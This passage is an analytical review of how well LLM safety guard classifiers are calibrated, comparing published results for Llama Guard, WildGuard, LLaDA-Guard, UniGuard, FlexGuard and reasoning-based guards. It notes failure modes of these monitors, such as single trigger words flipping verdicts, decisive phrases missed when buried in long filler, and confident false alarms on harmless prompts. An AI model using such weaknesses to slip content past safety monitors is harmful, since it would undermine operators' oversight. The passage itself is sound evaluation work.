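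GPT-4 labeled much of WildGuard's training set, so those examples have no human votes. If GPT-4 differs from people in consistent ways, a guard could learn those differences with full confidence. GPT-4 disagreed with the human majority on 18% of the labels for response harm, so a guard that copied its labels perfectly and was always nearly certain would be overconfident by about 18 points when judged against people. On prompts, the gap would be only about 8 points, well below the ECE of 19.7% that Liu and colleagues report for WildGuard on the WildGuardMix prompts.

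Discarding annotators' disagreement might not raise the measured ECE, because test labels are often majority votes too. Suppose each annotator has a two-thirds chance of calling a certain kind of text unsafe, independently of the others. A majority of three annotators would then call it unsafe 74% of the time. A guard that learned a probability of 0.74 would overstate how many people consider the text unsafe, but it would be perfectly calibrated on a test set labelled by the same kind of vote.

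Losing the vote shares matters more if the guard memorizes individual labels, because training on vote shares would have limited its confidence on texts that annotators disagreed about. A direct test would be to train the same model twice on the same texts, once with vote shares and once with majority labels, and compare the ECEs.

### The effect of one word

Liu and colleagues tested six guards on two prompts with almost no content: a single space and the word "unsafe" alone. The last column of the table shows how many times higher the odds of an "unsafe" verdict, P(unsafe) / P(safe), were for the word than for the space.

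| Guard | P(safe), blank prompt (%) | P(safe), "unsafe" (%) | Increase in the odds of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5 | 18.2 | 14 times |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9 | 83.5 | 18 times |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5 | 53.1 | 8 times |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 29.4 | 9.5 | 4 times |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 53.1 | 16.5 | 6 times |
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 92.0 | 17 times |

Guards assign very different probabilities of "safe" to a blank prompt, which suggests that they have different built-in biases. A high probability is not a mistake, because a blank prompt is harmless. *UniGuard* (2026) describes inputs without content as a way to detect a guard's default bias toward one verdict.

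These leanings seem to depend partly on how developers label doubtful text. On the blank prompt, Aegis-Guard-Defensive, which treats doubtful text as unsafe, gave "safe" a probability 24 points lower than its permissive counterpart did.

Measured in odds, WildGuard reacted to the word about twice as strongly as Llama Guard 3, even though its probability of "safe" fell by only 7.5 points, compared with 37.4 for Llama Guard 3. WildGuard's probability started at 99.5%, so a 17-fold fall in the odds still left it at 92.0%.

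Liu and colleagues conclude that one word can make many guards confidently predict "unsafe", but the word changed the verdict of only two of the six guards, the first Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard-Permissive. Aegis-Guard-Defensive classified even a blank prompt as unsafe, and the other three still gave "safe" the higher probability when the word was present.

A guard's leaning on a blank prompt may also be a poor guide to how it treats real text. WildGuard leaned most strongly towards "safe", yet it raised more false alarms than Llama Guard 3 in Hu's test. When Liu and colleagues used contextual calibration to cancel the leanings, WildGuard's average ECE on prompts rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. Its leaning on blank prompts is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of its calibration error.

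### Revealing a prompt piece by piece

Lek and colleagues measured the effect of individual phrases by revealing prompts from left to right and recalculating the probability of "unsafe" at each step. In their main example, an XSTest request involving a fictional owner's credit card details, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdict. Moving the phrase to another position could reverse a guard's decision. Another version tested whether the guards took the fictional owner into account or reacted only to the phrase.

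Lek and colleagues repeated the test on all of XSTest, revealing each prompt in steps of 10%. Existing guards often jumped from a low probability of "unsafe" to near-certainty when a suspicious fragment appeared. The researchers interpret these jumps as evidence that guards rely on shortcuts, which are features that separate safe from unsafe text in the training data without capturing what makes a text harmful. They argue that training on a single verdict encourages this because a guard can achieve a low loss without accounting for the rest of the text.

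A jump can be correct, because the first half of a question may be harmless and the next phrase may show that the request is harmful. But the guard shouldn't become nearly certain too early, since later words can make a request harmless. Of the partial prompts that a calibrated guard gives a 99% probability of being unsafe, 99% should turn out to be harmful once complete. Lek and colleagues don't report this share.

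Their ECEs for complete prompts also weaken the link between steep jumps and miscalibration. WildGuard is one of their two examples of steep jumps, and their own LLaDA-Guard responded more gradually. Yet WildGuard had the lower ECE on complete XSTest prompts, at 3.3% compared with 5.3% for LLaDA-Guard.

In another test, the team placed the decisive phrase at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt and added increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several guards' F1 fell sharply when the phrase came early in a long prompt. Lek and colleagues attribute this partly to causal attention, in which the model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones. The test measured only F1, so it doesn't show whether the guards also became more overconfident, as they would if they missed early phrases but remained confident.

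Guards may also raise more false alarms, and be more confident in them, when a harmless prompt contains more trigger words. NotInject has 113 harmless prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. Granite Guardian raised 2 false alarms in the first group, 6 in the second and 12 in the third. Its average confidence in them rose from 61% to 65% and then 71%, though these numbers of false alarms are small.

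### Sensitivity to rewording

None of these tests of words and phrases varies one possible cause of miscalibration and then measures ECE. Pinneri and Louizos came closest by training guards to be less sensitive to wording.

A guard model's verdict can depend on how a response is worded. One guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% probability of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%. In a larger test, six guards judged a set of responses and their paraphrases. When a guard gave the original response a 25% or lower probability of being safe, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the guard. When the probability was 75% or higher, this happened in less than 1% of cases. Some reversals may have been justified, because a language model wrote and checked the paraphrases and may have missed changes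 in meaning.

The researchers then fine-tuned each guard to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. On BeaverTails, ECE fell from 25.6% to 18.3% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 48.3% to 44.4% for ShieldGemma 9B, but it rose from 8.7% to 12.7% for Granite Guardian 8B. Accuracy rose by one to two points for all three, so the changes in ECE can't be attributed to wording sensitivity alone.

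A simpler explanation is that the training made the guards' scores less extreme, which would help an overconfident guard and harm a well-calibrated one. The temperatures that best corrected each guard are consistent with this. Llama Guard 3 8B needed a temperature of 5.0 before the training and 3.2 afterwards, so it became less overconfident. Granite Guardian 8B's temperature fell from 0.96, which is almost no correction, to 0.57. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, so the training apparently made this guard underconfident.

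Making a guard more consistent was not enough to improve its calibration. Training towards the plain average of the paraphrases' scores often produced the fewest reversals, but the six guards' average ECE stayed at 27.3%. The method that lowered average ECE to 24.2% usually set a more cautious target. That caution, rather than greater consistency, could have improved calibration on BeaverTails, because more than half of its items are harmful and Llama Guard 3 tends to miss them.

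## Do guards built differently have better calibration?

Some guards built differently are better calibrated, at least in their developers' own tests. The strongest evidence is for UniGuard, a small guard whose training penalizes unwarranted confidence. Without that penalty, its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 19 to 28 points higher on unfamiliar kinds of input. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE in its team's comparison, but by less than a point. Training on paraphrases improved the calibration of the Llama Guards but worsened that of a guard that was already well calibrated. Guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict end up with probabilities of almost exactly 0 or 1, and guards that grade severity don't give a probability of harm.

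### Which label better explains the text?

An ordinary guard reads a text and predicts one word, the verdict. LLaDA-Guard, built by Lek and colleagues, works in the opposite direction. It takes each label in turn as given and measures how well that label predicts the words of the text. If *x* is the text under judgement and *c* is its context (the prompt, when *x* is a response), the score is

*s* = ln P(*x* | *c*, unsafe) − ln P(*x* | *c*, safe)

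A positive score means that the text is more likely under the label "unsafe".

The guard is based on LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Most language models predict the next token from the earlier ones, but LLaDA fills in hidden tokens using the tokens on both sides. To estimate each likelihood, LLaDA-Guard hides a random 15% of the text's tokens, adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to the hidden ones, and scales the sum up to the whole text. It averages three estimates for each of the two labels, so one verdict takes six scoring passes instead of one.

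If safe and unsafe texts are equally common, Bayes' rule turns the score into a probability:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

If the share *h* of harmful texts is not one half, *s* in the formula has to be replaced with *s* + ln(*h* / (1 − *h*)). A score of 2 means a probability of 0.88 if half of the texts are harmful, but only 0.52 if 13% are, as in ToxicChat. LLaDA-Guard assumes that half are harmful on every dataset. Its ECE on ToxicChat was 4.0%, so the assumption did little visible harm there.

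Likelihood scores can still be extreme for long responses, because the evidence from each token adds up. If each token of a 100-token response is 5% more likely under "unsafe", the score is 4.9 and the probability is 0.99. With 20 such tokens, the probability is only 0.73. Training can correct for this, since the main part of the loss is cross-entropy on the resulting probability. A second part rewards the model for predicting the text well under its true label, which encourages it to account for every word, not only the most suspicious ones.

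LLaDA-Guard's average ECE over seven datasets was 8.75%, compared with 9.51% for Llama Guard 3, the best of the twelve released guards in the same test.

| Dataset | LLaDA-Guard ECE (%) | Llama Guard 3 ECE (%) | Lowest ECE among the released guards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 4.0 | 7.7 | 2.5 (ShieldGemma 9B) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 16.0 | 7.1 | 6.1 (ShieldGemma 27B) |
| XSTest | 5.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 (WildGuard) |
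| SafeRLHF | 4.8 | 7.4 | 3.8 (NemoGuard) |
| BeaverTails | 14.2 | 26.6 | 10.5 (Qwen3Guard 0.6B) |
| XSTest-Response | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 (WildGuard) |
| PHTest | 15.1 | 7.5 | 6.4 (ShieldGemma 2B) |

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE on only one dataset, XSTest-Response. Its lead over Llama Guard 3 depends on BeaverTails, without which Llama Guard 3 would have the lower average ECE (6.7% versus 7.9%). LLaDA-Guard's main advantage is consistency, as its highest ECE was 16.0%, while every released guard exceeded 20% on at least one dataset.

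It is unclear how much of the better calibration comes from the scoring method. Lek and colleagues also used LLaDA-Guard's weights to predict the verdict token directly, as an ordinary guard would. Averaged over five datasets, the likelihood scores had an AUPRC of 91.6% and an F1 of 83.3%, compared with 88.9% and 79.2% for the direct verdicts. (The paper gives the F1 for the likelihood scores as 86.0%, which doesn't fit its stated gain of 4.1 points.) The team did not report ECE for the direct verdicts, so the better calibration could just as well come from the base model or the training data.

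Even an ECE for the direct verdicts would not allow a fair comparison, because the training loss was designed for the likelihood scores and not for the verdict token. A fairer test would be to train LLaDA twice on the same 40,000 examples, once for each way of scoring. Averaging over several random maskings may also contribute to the guard's calibration. It gave a lower ECE than a single masking on validation data from Aegis 2.0, one of the guard's two training sources.

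### Training on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos kept the ordinary design and fine-tuned released guards to give a response and its paraphrases similar scores. The method needs no safety labels because training only moves the scores for all versions of a response towards a shared target.

The target depends on how the paraphrases' safety scores are distributed. If a few paraphrases score as much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, so the outliers don't pull it up. If a few score as much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

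On BeaverTails, Llama Guard 3 1B improved even more than the 8B version, with its ECE falling from 28.3% to 18.5%. The abstract reports improvements of up to 40%, but the largest relative reduction in the results is about 35%. ShieldGemma improved less, and Granite Guardian got worse.

The researchers also compared the method with temperature scaling, which needs labelled examples. The figures below come from a separate table in the paper, so some differ slightly from those earlier.

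| Guard | Original ECE (%) | Temperature scaling only (%) | Paraphrase training only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 28.7 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 12.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25.6 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 11.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.4 | 32.2 | 42.8 | 22.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.4 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 23.7 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 4.7 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
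| Mean | 27.4 | 20.1 | 24.3 | 13.5 |

Temperature scaling alone helped more on average than paraphrase training alone, and the combination did best. But the researchers capped the temperature at 5, and all four original Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models reached that limit. Paraphrase training made the scores less extreme, so the limit constrained the combination less. With a higher limit, temperature scaling alone might have come much closer to the combination.

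The model that checked the paraphrases also makes mistakes. On a public set of sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had nearly the same meaning. Requiring 95% confidence raised this to 83%. Some of the training may therefore have taught guards to give equal scores to responses that differ in substance. All the ECEs also come from one dataset, on which Llama Guard 3 is unusually poorly calibrated.

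### Agent logs and custom policies

A guard may have to judge the actions of an AI agent as well as prompts and responses. An agent uses software tools to carry out tasks, and a harmful step may appear only in the log of its actions. Some operators also write their own policies, so one product may allow text that another forbids. *UniGuard* tests guards on three benchmarks that cover these cases. ATBench contains agent logs, PolicyGuardBench pairs agent logs with a policy that they may violate, and DynaBench pairs conversations with custom policies.

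| Guard | ATBench ECE (%) | PolicyGuardBench ECE (%) | DynaBench ECE (%) | F1 on the three, in the same order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 38.9 | 32.3 | 41.3 | 7.3, 59.5, 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 49.2 | 41.4 | 39.5 | 9.8, 4.3, 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 35.0 | 37.6 | 15.4 | 8.3, 8.0, 70.4 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 33.6 | 46.3 | 44.7 | 71.1, 60.6, 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 45.0 | 15.2 | 8.2 | 7.1, 87.6, 72.0 |
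| DynaGuard | 22.0 | 45.7 | 19.4 | 60.5, 59.3, 75.5 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 66.4, 64.8, 74.9 |
| UniGuard 0.6B without its calibration loss | 26.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 | 66.0, 66.8, 74.8 |

Every public guard had an ECE above 30% on at least one of the three benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 was above 30% on all three, although it averaged 9.5% on the ordinary datasets that Lek and colleagues used. Its F1 of 7.3% on ATBench means it missed nearly all of the harmful logs. PolicyGuard, a guard for policy violations, did well on both policy benchmarks but had an ECE of 45.0% on ATBench. Specialization didn't guarantee good calibration. AgentDoG was built for agent logs and had the highest F1 on ATBench, yet its ECE there was 33.6%.

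UniGuard started as Qwen3Guard 0.6B. Its developers took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and wrote up each one in several forms, including a prompt, a conversation, an agent log and a log of several agents working together. The training set has 8,482 items. One part of the training loss is for giving correct verdicts, and another is for representing different forms of the same case similarly.

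The third part of the loss targets confidence. Let *c* be the guard's confidence in its verdict on one form of a case, and *r* the average probability it gives to the correct label on the other forms that share that label. The penalty is

0.2 × max(0, *c* − *r* − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, *r* − *c* − 0.05)²

A confidence within five points of the other forms' average adds no penalty. Beyond that, overconfidence is penalized twice as heavily as underconfidence. For example, a confidence of 0.95 when the other forms average 0.65 adds 0.0125 to the loss, while the reverse adds 0.00625. The developers chose this imbalance because a person can review an underconfident verdict, while an overconfident mistake takes effect automatically.

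The penalty misses some confident mistakes. Suppose the guard labels a harmful agent log safe with 0.95 confidence but gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.95 on every other form of the case. Then *c* equals *r*, so the penalty is zero, and only the part of the loss that rewards correct verdicts discourages the mistake.

Even so, the last two rows of the table are unusually direct evidence that a training method improved a guard's calibration. The two versions share a base model and training data and have almost the same F1, but adding the calibration loss cut ECE by 18.5 points on ATBench, 28.1 on PolicyGuardBench and 19.4 on DynaBench.

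Corrections applied after training left more calibration error than UniGuard, whose ECE averaged 7.9% over the three benchmarks. The average was 18.5% with temperature scaling, 15.3% with contextual calibration, and 10.2% with Thermometer, in which a second model predicts a suitable temperature. The F1 scores vary slightly between these versions. Temperature scaling can't cause that, so the versions may come from separate training runs.

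On ordinary prompts and responses, UniGuard was no better calibrated than Qwen3Guard, the guard it started from. Both had an average ECE of 6.5% over eight tests. Lek and colleagues reported much higher ECE for the same Qwen3Guard model. On OpenAI Moderation, they measured an ECE of 28.8% and an F1 of 66.1%, compared with 4.5% and 78.8% in the UniGuard team's test. The results probably differ because Lek and colleagues counted "controversial" text as unsafe and the UniGuard team did not.

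The team also used development data to choose a confidence threshold that let at least 80% of verdicts take effect without review. On the three benchmarks, the full UniGuard decided 73% to 78% of cases automatically, while the version without the calibration loss decided only 34% to 42%. The amount of review needed was therefore much easier to predict for the calibrated guard. Its automatic verdicts had a lower F1 (67% to 82%, compared with 80% to 88%), but they also included many more of the difficult cases. The two versions would have to be compared with the same share of cases decided automatically to show which better separates its mistakes from its correct verdicts.

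UniGuard does better than Llama Guard 3 on ATBench partly because it was trained on synthetic agent logs, while Llama Guard 3 is a guard for conversations. Real logs may be messier than synthetic ones. The policy benchmarks are a harder test for UniGuard because its training set contained no custom policies.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Some newer guards write out an argument, called a chain of thought, before they give a verdict. One is GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter guard for text and images. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were 0 or 1. The paper's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives a probability without writing anything and had an ECE of 4.3%.

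The paper gives no ECE for GuardReasoner-VL, but because its scores are so extreme, its ECE should be close to its error rate. ResponseGuard was wrong in 17.2% of cases, and the two guards had similar F1 scores on responses (77.3% for ResponseGuard and 76.6% for GuardReasoner-VL). If their error rates are similar too, GuardReasoner-VL's ECE is about 17%. The guards also differ in their base models and in how they produce a score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

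The verdict token saturates because it comes after the argument. If *r* stands for a chain of thought, then

P(unsafe | text) = Σᵣ P(*r* | text) × P(unsafe | text, *r*)

An ordinary guard directly estimates the probability that a request is unsafe. A reasoning guard writes one chain of reasoning and then estimates that probability given the chain. If the chain concludes that the request is harmful, "unsafe" is almost certain to follow. The guard may have been close to writing a chain that argued the opposite, but that doubt affects which chain it writes, not the probability of "unsafe" once the chain is written.

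Training probably strengthens the effect. The public GuardReasoner training set pairs each label with a written argument. The verdict is easy to predict from an argument that supports it, so the guard can learn to copy the argument's conclusion with near-certainty. When it later writes a mistaken argument, it copies that conclusion just as confidently.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) make a closer comparison by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the GuardReasoner data and running the same model with and without reasoning. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

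The team also interrupted the reasoning after every token and measured the probability of "unsafe". In one example, which used a Llama model without safety fine-tuning, the probability for a harmless ToxicChat message rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. The average over many false alarms rose in the same way. Selecting only false alarms makes some rise inevitable, because they have to end above 50%, but the probabilities approached certainty.

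Reasoning improved accuracy on average but made the scores less useful at strict thresholds. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of harmful items and flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. When Chegini and colleagues raised the threshold until at most 1% of harmless items were flagged, the reasoning version caught only 13.8% of harmful items, while the same model without reasoning caught 40.0%. This is a ranking failure, because no threshold can separate mistakes from correct verdicts if they all have scores near 1. Combining the scores from the two modes recovered most of the benefits of each.

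Having GuardReasoner-VL reason several times and counting the verdicts would recover little of the lost uncertainty. Two independently written chains of reasoning led to different verdicts on only 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images. If *q* is the share of chains that reach the less common verdict on a text, two chains disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at least *q*. The average *q* on text is therefore at most 2.5%, so the vote would give an average confidence of at least 97.5%. The guard's F1 on text responses was 78.8%, so it is wrong far more often than that confidence implies.

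*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found similar stability in a text-only guard, where writing a new reasoning chain changed the majority verdict on about 5% of inputs. The guard's internal state indicated the final verdict early in the chain. Na also trained a 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data with and without the written arguments, and the average F1 was 81.4% either way. These results conflict with those of Chegini and colleagues, who found that reasoning improved accuracy and whose 9%-to-99% example shows the verdict changing during the reasoning. The models and training differ, so both results may be right. In both studies, reasoning pushed scores to the extremes and lowered recall at strict thresholds.

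Saturation may not be inevitable. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), which tests models on scientific questions, found that scores were extreme in the reasoning models gpt-oss and Magistral but less so in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. It suggests that the training process matters more than reasoning itself, but it did not test this by varying the training. It also distinguishes saturation from ordinary overconfidence, because no later correction can restore the lost differences between scores.

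### Severity scores

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a severity score from 0 to 100. Operators choose their own threshold, with suggested values of 20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one.

Severity can be low when the probability of a violation is high, and vice versa. A mild insult may have a severity of 25, yet a guard could assign a probability near 1 that it breaks a strict rule against insults. An ambiguous question about chemicals may have only a 10% chance of being part of a plan to poison someone, but the harm would be extreme if it were. If a severity score of 50 is right, the text is unsafe under the strict and moderate policies and safe under the loose one. The probability of a violation is therefore near 1 under the first two policies and near 0 under the third, so the score doesn't mean that half of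 such texts are harmful.

FlexGuard's developers call its score calibrated, but only in the sense that they made its training scores consistent with the dataset's labels. They didn't match the scores to any frequency of harm. A large language model produced the training scores by grading each text against written criteria. Some grades contradicted the dataset's label, so the developers rescaled the grades to between 0 and 40 for texts labelled safe and between 40 and 100 for texts labelled unsafe. A grade of 70 became 28 for a text labelled safe and 82 for one labelled unsafe.

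The grades track human judgements of severity. On 1,000 texts, their rank correlation with five severity levels assigned by people was 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses, where 1 would mean the same order. These figures are for the grading model, not for FlexGuard, which learned from it. FlexGuard also writes out its reasoning, but its score is a number in the text rather than the probability of a verdict token, so it can take intermediate values.

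Ding and colleagues compared guards on 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses, with a separate threshold for each guard and policy. FlexGuard's lowest F1 on prompts across the three policies was 78.3%, compared with 67.1% for Qwen3Guard 8B, 59.2% for WildGuard and 54.0% for Llama Guard 3. F1 varies between policies partly because it tends to fall when harmful texts are rarer, and half of the texts are unsafe under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one. With that change, the F1 of a guard that catches 90% of harmful texts and flags 10% of harmless ones would fall from 90% to 82%.

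Llama Guard 3's probabilities seem to contain little information about severity. Under the strict policy, its F1 was 66.67% on both prompts and responses, which is what a guard would get by flagging everything. On prompts under the other two policies, choosing a new threshold gave the same F1 as the default. One would expect this if most of its scores are so close to 0 or 1 that moving the threshold between them changes few verdicts.

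To get a probability from FlexGuard, an operator would have to label a sample of their own traffic under their own policy, then calculate the share of texts in each score range that violate it. A score of 50 might mean a 90% chance of a violation on one platform and a 20% chance on another.
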